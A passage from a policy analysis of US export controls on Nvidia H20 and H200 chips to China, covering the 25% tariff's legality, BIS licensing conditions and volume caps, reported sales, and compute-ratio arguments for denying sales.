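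The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that the government may have chosen a tariff to collect its share without breaking the ban on licence fees. The BIS rule does not mention the 25% tariff, which customs officers collect under a separate law, so nobody formally pays BIS for a licence.

Trump based the tariff on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows the president to "adjust the imports" of a product if the commerce secretary finds that imports threaten national security. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that this power includes charging money. In February 2026 the court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that a law on economic emergencies does not let the president impose tariffs, but it contrasted that law with Section 232, which does.

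The dispute is about whether this tariff adjusts imports at all. The commerce secretary had found that the United States relied too heavily on foreign chips. A tariff could address that by making imported chips more expensive for American buyers, but this one exempts most of those purchases. It applies to chips that enter the country only because BIS requires them to be tested there. The Congressional Research Service observes that the administration might appear to be adjusting imports in order to impose tariffs, the reverse of what the statute allows.

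The government can respond that some chips for domestic use might fall outside the exemptions and face the tariff. It can also argue that the tariff gives companies some incentive to make chips in the United States, because chips made there would avoid it. Courts have traditionally given presidents latitude under Section 232, though a 2024 Supreme Court decision on how judges read statutes may weaken that tradition.

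The same arguments apply to the ban on licence fees. Defenders can argue that the tariff is not a fee for the licence, because a chip made in Arizona and sold to China would need a licence but owe no tariff. Critics can reply that the tariff and the licensing rule came out within a day of each other, cover the same chips and carry out a deal the president had announced as a single bargain. The Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting the fee ban, so it is hard to predict which argument a court would accept.

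Routing chips through the United States may have weakened the government's position under the Export Clause. The H20 could go directly from Taiwan to China, so the government could argue that it was not an American export, but the H200 has to leave from the United States. The government can still say that it taxes the chip on arrival, not on departure. However, the Supreme Court looks at how a tax works in practice, and Dong argues that a charge at a compulsory stop on the way to China is in substance a tax on exporting.

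The tariff supplied the published rule that had been missing and gave the government a better defence against the fee ban, but the government lost its geographical defence. The payment is still open to the objection that it is the price of a licence, because Trump said in December that the United States was getting 25% of the chips' dollar value in return for allowing the sales.

### Who could challenge the charge

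Even with a strong legal argument, a plaintiff in federal court must show an injury that the government's action caused and that a ruling could repair. Nvidia has the most obvious claim because it pays the tariff, but it has a good reason not to sue, because the government could stop granting the licences if Nvidia won.

Dong, of Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, proposes many other plaintiffs, including cloud companies that could lose Chinese customers, American AI developers who compete with the buyers, and firms whose own chip orders might arrive later because TSMC is busy making H200s. Dong argues that their injuries come from the licences, and that the licences would not exist without the payment.

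A lawsuit by Nvidia's competitors could leave them worse off. A judge could strike down the charge but leave the licences in place, which would make Nvidia's Chinese sales more profitable. States with a corporate income tax avoid this problem because their injury comes from the charge itself, which reduces Nvidia's taxable profit and so the tax they collect. Their loss would be small, since each state taxes only the share of the profit that its formula assigns to it.

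In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service described only one related case. Two Nvidia shareholders had sued the company in Delaware, citing the fee ban, but they asked only to see company records.

### What the tariff may have raised

If the tariff applied to the full price of the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales that Reuters reported for the quarter to 25 October 2026, the calculation is simple:

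$2.4 billion × 25% = $600 million

At the earlier rate of 15%, the same sales would have yielded $360 million.

The true figure could be lower. Customs charges the tariff on the value the importer declares on arrival, which may differ from the price the Chinese customer pays. If the declared value were half the sale price, the government would collect $300 million. Nvidia also did not break down the $2.4 billion, which may include products that the tariff does not cover.

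Nvidia appears to bear the cost of the tariff. In its August 2026 quarterly report, Nvidia (2026) said it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers and did not expect to. Its average gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 75% that quarter. At that margin, $2.4 billion of sales would leave $1.8 billion, and a $600 million tariff would take a third of it. The margin on older Hopper chips may well differ, but the example shows why Nvidia would accept the tariff, since it would still keep $1.2 billion that it could not earn without licences.

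Receipts in the previous quarter were much smaller. Nvidia said Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue, so a 25% charge would have raised at most about $220 million. There may be no receipts in the next quarter. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that Nvidia left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast when it stopped shipping.

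### Whether a price makes the controls negotiable

Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected to the 15% payment within days. He warned that China and American allies would conclude that US security principles were "negotiable for the right fee". Sydney Kamlager-Dove, another House Democrat, feared a precedent in which licences are "sold to the highest bidder", according to a statement from the committee's Democrats. The two introduced the *BIS License Fee Prohibition Act*, which would require the government to return any such fee to the licence holder.

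Critics of the payment argued that officials deciding on a licence are supposed to judge whether that particular sale would harm American security. If it would, a payment to the Treasury does not make the chip less useful in a supercomputer. If it would not, the government has no security reason to hold up the sale, and the payment is simply a tax on it. The Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank, likewise argued that officials should decide each application on its national security merits, however hard that judgement may be.

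The administration replied that it had never offered the important chips for sale. Trump called the H20 obsolete, and Bessent presented the payment as a gain for taxpayers from sales that posed no security problem. On this view, the government decides whether a sale is safe before it considers the price. Many decisions also fall between clearly safe and clearly dangerous, and governments routinely weigh a modest risk against other benefits. American weapons makers also need the magnets, so although trading a chip control for them may make the controls negotiable, it exchanges one security interest for another.

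That reply is more convincing about the trade talks than about the money. The $600 million is about what the federal government takes in every hour, so it could hardly compensate for a serious military risk. Officials also probably didn't approve the sales mainly to raise such a small sum. Their belief in lock-in and the talks with Beijing are more plausible motives.

The order of events still supports the critics on one point, because it suggests that the payments were not limited to harmless chips. In August 2025 the administration defended the payment by stressing how weak the H20 was. Bessent alluded to more deals of this kind that same month, according to Reason. Four months later the administration offered the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance, and raised the rate to 25%.

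Even with the payments, the government has not allowed every chip to be sold to China. The Chinese licences that Nvidia has disclosed cover Hopper chips but not the newer Blackwell generation. In November 2026, when the government was already collecting a tariff on sales to China, BIS tightened its rules on remote access to chips abroad. Revenue has not stopped the government from adding controls, but the sums have been small and the sales brief. The critics' fear would be better tested if the tariff brought in billions of dollars a year and an official had to recommend giving that up.

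## The approval of the stronger H200

On 11 August 2025, the day he confirmed the 15% payment for the H20, Trump suggested he might let Nvidia sell China a weakened Blackwell chip. He spoke of taking "30 per cent to 50 per cent off of it", according to CP24 (2025), and expected Huang to visit him again about it. The administration later rejected that chip and in December approved the H200, an older product that Nvidia had not weakened.

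### From the B30A to the H200

Nvidia's proposed reduced Blackwell chip, the B30A, had roughly half the performance of the B300. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that opposed the sale, predicted that Nvidia would also charge about half as much for it. The paper estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost about 20% more than an equally powerful one built from B300s.

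IFP put the B30A's TPP at more than 12 times the H20's, which implies a score above 28,000. The minimum of 14,400 given earlier was based on the 16-bit speed of the B100, a slower chip than the B300. Blackwell chips, unlike Hopper chips, can also calculate with 4-bit numbers. The B300 does this three times as fast as it does 8-bit arithmetic, which raises its TPP. The higher figure overstates the B30A's advantage in training, since IFP knew of no leading developer that was training large models at 4 bits in late 2025.

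Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Trump told reporters afterwards that they had discussed Nvidia's access to China in general but not Blackwell, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn’t Cover Blackwell* (2025). A *Wall Street Journal* story printed in Mint attributes the omission to Trump's advisers, almost all of whom opposed selling Blackwell chips. The opponents included Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, and Lutnick, who had defended the H20 sales in July. The administration was also preparing other concessions in return for rare-earth magnets.

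The H20 no longer had much appeal in China. Two people familiar with the Chinese market doubted that Beijing would soon change its stance on Nvidia's chips because it expected Chinese rivals to catch up with the H20, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia’s Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025). One of them said the B30A would still be of interest if Washington approved it. The day after the summit, Huang said he hoped to sell Blackwell chips in China "someday" but had no current plans to, Fortune (2025) reported. In November the administration decided against such sales, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

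Trump announced the H200 decision on social media on 8 December, after weeks of discussion with advisers. He said that Xi had responded favourably and that only "approved customers" would receive the chips, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). AMD and Intel would get the same terms. The Express Tribune (2025) noted that Trump did not say how many chips Nvidia could sell or what conditions would apply.

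According to ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*, officials saw the H200 as a compromise between selling China Blackwell chips and selling it no American chips, which they believed would help Huawei. The H200 was a generation behind what American companies were buying but strong enough that Chinese companies wanted it. ITIF (2025), a technology think tank that supported much of the decision, pointed out that Nvidia had introduced the H200's Hopper design in 2022 and would replace Blackwell in 2026. The H200 was also a practical choice because Nvidia did not need to design a new chip and already had about 700,000 H200s in stock.

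IFP's cost estimates support the idea of a compromise for training. A cluster of H200s would cost about 50% more than an equally powerful Blackwell cluster, compared with 20% more for B30As. For inference, the extra cost was much smaller, because an H200 offered about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as a B300. The chip's age was a weaker argument, since 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips in December 2025.

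### Which chips the January 2026 rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its licensing rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later. The rule moves a chip from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

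A chip has to meet both limits. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, a critique from the Council on Foreign Relations, presents them as alternatives, but the regulation joins them with "and". The difference matters for the B30A because its bandwidth is well under the bandwidth limit but its TPP, by IFP's estimate, is well over the TPP limit.

| Chip | TPP | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Under both limits | 25% tariff applies |
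|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 to 21,000 | 5,800 to 6,200 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia B30A | Over 28,000 | About 4,000 | No | No |

The limits are well above the H200's performance, apparently to include AMD's MI325X, which the rule also gives as an example. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) sets out the two narrow performance ranges that the tariff covers. The H200 falls in one and the MI325X in the other. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank critical of the sales, infers that the administration meant to license only those two chips. The H100 also qualifies for case-by-case review, but the government would collect no tariff on it.

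The performance limits keep Blackwell chips out of China, but they apply to each chip, so buyers can make up for slower chips by linking more of them. BIS can also raise the limits quickly, because export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and invite comments. CNAS described the rule as a statement of current policy, since the administration could change it at any time or approve sales beyond it.

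Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries and for Chinese companies' data centres abroad. McGuire observes that this stops Chinese companies from using the chips to compete with American cloud providers in other countries, but it also puts every licensed chip inside China, where BIS is least able to check on it.

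### The volume cap and American supply

An exporter's shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of its shipments of the same chip for use in the United States. The rule measures both in total processing performance (TPP), which gives the same result as counting units because the chip is the same. American shipments are counted from the chip's launch to the date of the application.

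CNAS started from an estimate that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s in total and assumed that 85% went to American customers:

2,000,000 × 85% × 50% = 850,000

McGuire treated all 2 million as American sales, which put the cap at about 1 million. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), projected that the combined allowance for Nvidia and AMD chips would grow by the equivalent of 150,000 H200s a quarter, then level off as American customers moved to newer models. CNAS expected little growth because those customers had mostly moved already.

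BIS wrote that the conditions should prevent China's computing capability from exceeding America's. The cap limits sales, but 850,000 H200s would have about twice the total processing performance of the chips CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. The cap also applies to each model separately, so if BIS licensed the H100 too, McGuire estimated, China could buy perhaps another million chips. A chip designed only for China would have a cap of zero because it would have no American sales. In that respect, the rule reversed the approach behind the H20, which Nvidia designed for China.

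The exporter must also certify that its sales to China will not delay any existing or new American order for its advanced chips, including newer models, and will not use factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users.

If BIS applied this condition strictly, it could block most sales. TSMC makes the H200 with the same manufacturing process and packaging as Blackwell chips, and CNAS quotes TSMC's chief executive saying that capacity for advanced chips was "about three times short" of demand. Memory makers had also sold most or all of their 2026 output of high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia could argue that the 700,000 H200s it had in stock needed no further factory time, but that argument would not cover new production. Virginia Business' *US approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China with some conditions* (2026) reports that Huang said in January that Nvidia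 was increasing H200 output to meet demand from China and elsewhere.

If BIS applied the condition loosely, an exporter could just assert that no American customer would lose out. IAPS points out that BIS cannot see TSMC's order book. An American customer whose chips arrive late might complain, but would have to show that a Chinese order caused the delay, and TSMC has no reason to volunteer that information. McGuire adds that officials would struggle to prove that an exporter had knowingly made a false statement. The certification does not protect buyers in allied countries, so Nvidia could comply by making them wait.

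### Testing, customer screening and military use

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the licence application states. It checks their TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of their links to other chips. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale.

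The testing guards against an exporter shipping a stronger chip under the name of a permitted one. The laboratory may test a sample it selects from each batch, so it could miss a few stronger chips. That risk is small for the H200, a standard product with published specifications. Testing in the United States also cannot show who will use the chips later, but it does bring them into the country, where the 25% tariff can apply.

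Several conditions concern remote use, because a company that buys H200s could rent them out through a cloud service. The exporter must describe to BIS how the buyer screens its own customers and list the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and four other places. It must also describe the physical security of the site.

Cloud companies also may not pass the parameters of a model trained on the chips to any user not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Taken literally, this would stop a company such as Alibaba, which publishes many of its models for anyone to download, from publishing one trained on its licensed H200s. It is hard to see how BIS would enforce this or prove which chips had trained a model.

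IAPS argues that BIS has almost no leverage once the chips are in China. It cannot switch off an H200 remotely, and a buyer that receives hundreds of thousands of chips in one transaction has little reason to fear losing the next licence. Actual deliveries were much smaller, so buyers that wanted more chips had some reason to follow the rules. But CNAS notes that Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services, which makes it unrealistic to expect a Chinese cloud company to report military or security customers to an American agency.

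Mayer Brown reported that Congress had approved at least $10 million to enforce restrictions on who uses these chips and for what. The money could pay for more investigators but would not give them access to Chinese data centres.

The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. The ban also covers remote access by military users. It works best against buyers that are openly part of the armed forces, but the Chinese military often gives AI work to other organisations. Research by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited by CNAS, found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations with several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership.

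The Commerce Department approved Tencent to buy H200s even though, as McGuire notes, the US Defense Department lists it as a Chinese military company. That list does not itself prohibit an export licence, so the approval did not necessarily break the rule, but it shows how much discretion the condition leaves officials. CNAS proposed requiring chips to report their location, which could reveal that a chip had been moved to a military site but not that someone at such a site was using a chip remotely.

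McGuire concluded that the rule would block most or all sales if BIS implemented it faithfully, and otherwise would address none of the security concerns. That may be too stark, since BIS could turn down a suspicious buyer even if it could not verify every promise. But most of the conditions rely on statements by companies that want the sale to go ahead, so their strength depends on how willing BIS is to question those statements before it grants a licence.

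Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave a different reason for the policy in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). He said controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is a form of the lock-in argument.

### Orders, licences and sales

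Demand at first seemed high. According to Virginia Business, Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese technology companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s at about $27,000 each. Those orders would have been worth at least $54 billion. The number of chips ordered was nearly three times Nvidia's stock and more than twice the cap that CNAS calculated.

Deliveries were slow to start. *Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that Nvidia had licences for limited quantities but expected no meaningful shipments in the near term because of restrictions by both governments. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that very few H200s and equivalent chips had shipped, calling the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin,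 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

Sales then rose to the $2.4 billion that Nvidia disclosed for the quarter to 25 October. At the reported price, that is about 89,000 chips:

$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000

Reuters reported in November that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. If all ten approved buyers had obtained that many, the total would be 100,000, close to the number implied by the $2.4 billion in revenue. Both figures are rough, because the price may have changed and the revenue may include other Hopper chips, but Nvidia appears to have sold only about a tenth of what the cap allowed. Some 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong that autumn pending Beijing's approval, so the cap was probably not what limited sales.

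The later licences may also have received less scrutiny than the rule implied. In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed BIS staff in the preceding months to approve H200 sales faster. Two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over objections from other departments, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026).

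The account relies on unnamed sources. The licensing procedure lets senior officials settle disagreements, so overruling another department is not improper in itself. The timing of the pressure is more troubling, because BIS staff had to judge promises about supply, remote users and military links that were difficult to verify even with plenty of time. IAPS had warned in January that political pressure to approve exports would make such checks even harder.

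### The halt in November 2026

Nvidia gave no reason for the halt that Kress announced on 17 November. The American approval was still in place, so Beijing, Nvidia, or both were probably responsible.

Beijing's import limits are an obvious possible explanation for the halt. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that China had already been refusing most H200 deliveries, but enough chips had got through in the previous quarter to earn Nvidia $2.4 billion. The limits would explain a complete stop only if they had tightened since then, or if Nvidia no longer thought the remaining sales worth the trouble.

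Nvidia also had its own reasons to reconsider. Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had just resigned, and BIS had just issued its remote-access rule. On the day of the call, Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Harvey Jones, the newly appointed chair, as saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace". The timing is consistent with the new leadership deciding to reduce political risk, but this evidence is only circumstantial.

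Huang's return as chief executive by 3 December makes it more important to know why the shipments stopped. If the interim leadership had stopped them to avoid trouble in Washington, he could try to restart them under the existing licences, but his return would make little difference if Chinese customers could no longer get permission to import the chips.

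## The case for denial: computing power and the American lead

Nvidia's halt in November 2026 gave the opponents of chip sales, at least for a while, what they had wanted since before the H20 ban. Their argument has five steps:

1. Computing power largely determines how capable a country's AI is and how widely the country can use it.
2. China has too little computing power and cannot make enough chips to catch up.
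3. American chips would add to China's supply, because Chinese factories already sell all the AI chips they can make.
4. A lead in AI matters for American security.
5. Sales to China therefore cost the United States more than they earn.

Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* made most of this argument in January 2025, when Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China without a licence, and said the government should ban that chip too. Amodei runs Anthropic, an American AI company that competes with DeepSeek, so he has a commercial interest in the outcome.

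In July 2025, after the government promised to license the H20 again, 20 former officials and policy specialists objected in a letter to the commerce secretary (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions*, 2025). The signatories included Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, and people from IFP and CNAS, two think tanks that later criticised the H200 sales. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) went further and argued that the government should block all AI chip exports to China.

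### From computing power to capability

AI models improve fairly steadily as developers use more computing power to train them. Amodei illustrates this with invented figures. If a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model might solve 40% and a $100 million model 60%. On those figures, each tenfold increase adds 20 points, so a ninefold advantage in computing power would add about 19 points and a fourfold advantage about 12. A country whose advantage fell from ninefold to fourfold could therefore keep most of its lead in capability.

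Developers use the chips for research and for serving users, as well as for training finished models. OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates from press reports that in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training and the other half for serving users. A developer with few chips can try fewer ideas, so it finds fewer improvements. It can also serve fewer customers, which leaves it less money to buy chips.

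David Feith, who signed the July letter, writes that frontier AI "increasingly rewards scale". Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, expects scale to matter more as AI systems do more of the research. A company with more chips could then run more copies of a model as researchers, and a country could run more as workers across its economy or armed forces.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China's total number of chips matters less than whether it can gather enough of them in one place for a leading developer. Ten companies with 60,000 chips each have the same total as one company with 600,000, but none of the ten could complete the same training run as quickly. The Chinese government could push companies to pool their chips, although they compete with one another and need many of those chips for their own customers.

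### What 600,000 H200s could train

Suppose a single developer had used all of the roughly 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong for one training run lasting 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a large, well-run job might reach 40% of that speed:

600,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 2 × 10²⁷ operations

That is 2 × 10²⁷ operations. The same run on 10,000 H200s, about the number that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained, would do about 3 × 10²⁵.

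Leading developers seldom publish the size of their training runs, so the size of a 2026 run has to be extrapolated. Outside estimates usually put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the computing power needed for a frontier training run has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018. Three years of growth at that rate gives about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations for 2026. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) uses a rate of about five times a year, which gives 2.5 × 10²⁷.

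The 600,000 chips could therefore have supported a training run about as large as the trend implies for the best American models of 2026. A company with 10,000 chips could match the size of GPT-4's training run but would reach only 1% or 2% of the 2026 figure in the same 100 days. Using 8-bit arithmetic, as more developers are starting to do, would double both totals.

Training one model on all the chips would be difficult. IFP lists the maximum power of an eight-chip H200 server as 10.2 kilowatts, so 75,000 servers would draw up to 765 megawatts, not counting cooling. The cluster would be more than twice the size of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which McGuire describes as the largest AI data centre operating in December 2025, with the equivalent of 275,000 H200s. If ten companies shared the chips equally, each could do about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. None would be likely to use all of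 its chips for one training run, because its researchers and customers would need them too.

### How large the American advantage is

Some estimates of the American lead compare all the computing power each country has, including chips bought years ago. Others compare only what one year's production adds, and they show a much larger lead because American supply has been growing faster.

Parrack puts the total American advantage at about nine to one. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026. CSIS compared the number of chips, projecting 14.3 million in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, a ratio of about three to one. It noted that the gap in computing power was larger because the American chips were faster.

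Figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, make seven or nine more believable than three. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) smuggled into China through 2025. That is about a third of the country's total, which would be about 2 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had 1.7 million at the end of that year. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's share at about 5 million, a quarter of the world's total, and that of the five largest American data-centre companies at more than 70%. The companies control these chips, though some are outside the United States.

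McGuire compared Nvidia's annual production with Huawei's, assuming that Nvidia would make 6.75 million AI chips in 2026. Even if Huawei made 2 million, a deliberately generous figure, it would produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. If it made 1 million, it would produce under 3%. The comparison leaves out Google and AMD on the American side and Cambricon on the Chinese side, but McGuire expected that including them would widen the gap.

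IFP estimated that, without sales or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026, measured in 8-bit arithmetic. If American companies made full use of the 4-bit arithmetic that Blackwell chips offer, the ratio would rise to 49. With unlimited H200 sales, the ratio would fall to between 1.3 and 4.0 at 8 bits, or between 2.1 and 6.7 with 4-bit arithmetic, though IFP's summary gives 1.2 as the lowest figure. Unlimited sales of the B30A could have reduced the ratio to 4.0 or even put China slightly ahead.

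These results assume that Chinese buyers would spend as much on H200s as they would have on B30As, but get only 70% as much computing power for the money. They also assume that the Chinese government would contribute up to $15 billion and, in some scenarios, that factories would make fewer Blackwell chips for American customers to free capacity for H200s.

| Estimate | Computing power compared | Sales to China | American multiple of China's |
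|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Chips installed at the end of 2025, all counted equally | Actual | 3 |
| Freedom Frequency | Total capacity in late 2026 | Actual | About 7 |
| Parrack | Total capacity in late 2026 | Actual | About 9 |
| McGuire | Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | None | 25 or more |
| IFP | Chips made in 2026 | None, and no smuggling | 21 to 49 |
| IFP | Chips made in 2026 | Unlimited H200s | 1.3 to 6.7 |
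| IFP | Chips made in 2026 | Unlimited B30As | 0.9 to 4.0 |

The number of chips sold affects the result most. Changing from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic raises IFP's ratio by at most a factor of 2.3, while unlimited sales reduce the 8-bit ratio by a factor of 5 to 16. The Carnegie Endowment likewise wrote that the important question was whether China would get a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million. IFP assumes smuggling only in the cases with H200 sales, which somewhat exaggerates the effect of sales.

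The effect of sales also depends on how many chips China makes itself. In CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, McGuire wrote that 3 million H200s would at least triple the computing power China could add in 2026, which implies Chinese production equivalent to up to 1.5 million H200s. A month later he calculated that 1 million H200s would raise the amount installed by 250%, which implies production equivalent to 400,000. His longer paper had used high production figures to avoid overstating the effect of sales. CNAS averaged two outside forecasts to estimate Chinese production at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s.

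Nvidia appears to have sold about 89,000 H200s in the quarter to October 2026. Those chips would add about 23% to CNAS's figure for China's annual production, compared with about 230% for the full amount that CNAS thought the American rule allowed. IFP's scenarios were larger still because IFP published them before the government announced a cap. They are therefore a warning about what unlimited sales could do, but they describe the actual sales poorly.

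### Chinese accounts of the shortage

Chinese sources support the claim of a shortage. According to CFR, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and China's premier, Li Qiang, have both publicly said that a lack of American chips constrains Chinese AI. McGuire adds that DeepSeek repeated the complaint in its technical paper for the V3.2 model in December 2025.

Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* cites a July 2025 interview in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that also acknowledged that the Nvidia chip then available to China was inadequate for training trillion-parameter models. The Observatory calls that chip the H200, but only the H20 could have been eligible at the time.

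Developers everywhere say they want more chips, and a Chinese company might blame American controls for a disappointing model. The premier's remark is more persuasive than a company's because complaining about dependence on Nvidia is awkward for a government that promotes Chinese chips.

A lack of money may also limit Chinese developers. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that these developers, especially start-ups, lack computing power because of both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft's capital spending on AI was about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But McGuire argues that Chinese companies spend less on data centres mainly because they cannot buy enough chips to fill them.

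The largest Chinese companies' orders suggest that they were limited more by the supply of chips than by money. The Americans for Responsible Innovation letter cites $16 billion of H20 orders from Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba. The reported orders for more than 2 million H200s would have cost at least $54 billion, about as much as Alibaba's three-year spending plan. Buyers who expect rationing may order more than they need, but few would order this much if they couldn't afford a good part of it. Start-ups without a large parent company are more likely to run short of money first.

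IFP argued that if Chinese factories already sell every AI chip they can make, an imported H200 adds to China's total supply without taking a sale from Huawei. It added that Beijing would keep reserving part of the market for Chinese chips anyway. This reasoning is convincing for a single year in which production is fixed. Over several years, allowing or banning H200 sales could change how much Chinese companies invest in new factories, so the 2026 estimates do not settle the longer-term effect.

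### Algorithmic efficiency and DeepSeek

The best-known objection to the case for denial is based on DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024. V3 came close to leading American models on some important tasks, and the company reported a training cost of about $6 million. Critics of the controls concluded that good engineering could make up for a shortage of chips.

Amodei replied that the comparison was wrong because the $6 million covered one training run, not the research behind it. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. He guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of the number of chips the main American companies had. He said Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars, not billions, to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 9-to-12-month-old model that he considered better than DeepSeek's.

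He also argued that V3's cost was normal for its date. By his estimate, the cost of training a model to a given standard was falling about fourfold a year, so matching a year-old American model should cost about a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be behind those models by roughly another factor of two. A cost of one eighth would then be on trend:

¼ × ½ = ⅛

The fourfold rate and the factor of two are Amodei's guesses, and he was comparing a rival's product with his company's. The reported chip count comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and he acknowledged he could not be certain of it. His point about the $6 million is stronger because DeepSeek's figure covered only the training run.

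Amodei predicted that developers would spend the savings from more efficient training on larger models rather than buy fewer chips. That has held up well. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from 386,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025, the year after V3 appeared. Chinese companies also placed large orders for H20s and then H200s.

Efficiency does limit what denial can achieve, because it lets a developer with fewer chips reach today's frontier later. Suppose training becomes four times as efficient each year, as Amodei guessed, and the follower's training runs also grow 4.2-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives growth of about 17-fold a year in effective computing power. A follower that starts with a ninth of the leader's computing power would reach the leader's present level in a little over nine months:

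log 9 ÷ log 17 ≈ 0.78 years

The leader would have advanced further by then, so the follower would stay about nine months behind as long as both grew at the same rate. If sales halved the gap to 4.5-fold, the lag would shorten to about six months. If the follower could not enlarge its training runs at all, it could advance only through efficiency gains, and the lag would be about 19 months.

The calculation is crude because part of Amodei's fourfold rate comes from better hardware, which also contributes to the growth of training runs, and because a national ratio may differ from the ratio between two companies. But it suggests that chip controls can delay Chinese developers by months rather than permanently keep a given capability from them. The delay depends heavily on whether China's computing power keeps growing. McGuire expects it to grow much more slowly than demand, in which case the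 delay should lengthen.

DeepSeek's early success is weaker evidence than either side has claimed. Amodei, who supports the controls, wrote that the company was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals. Many of its chips were H800s, which Nvidia had probably shipped before the 2023 rules, or H20s, which were still legal to export. DeepSeek's V3 model therefore cannot show that a developer does well without good chips, and it is little evidence of how well the controls work, because they had not yet caused a severe shortage.

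### Military use and the value of a lead

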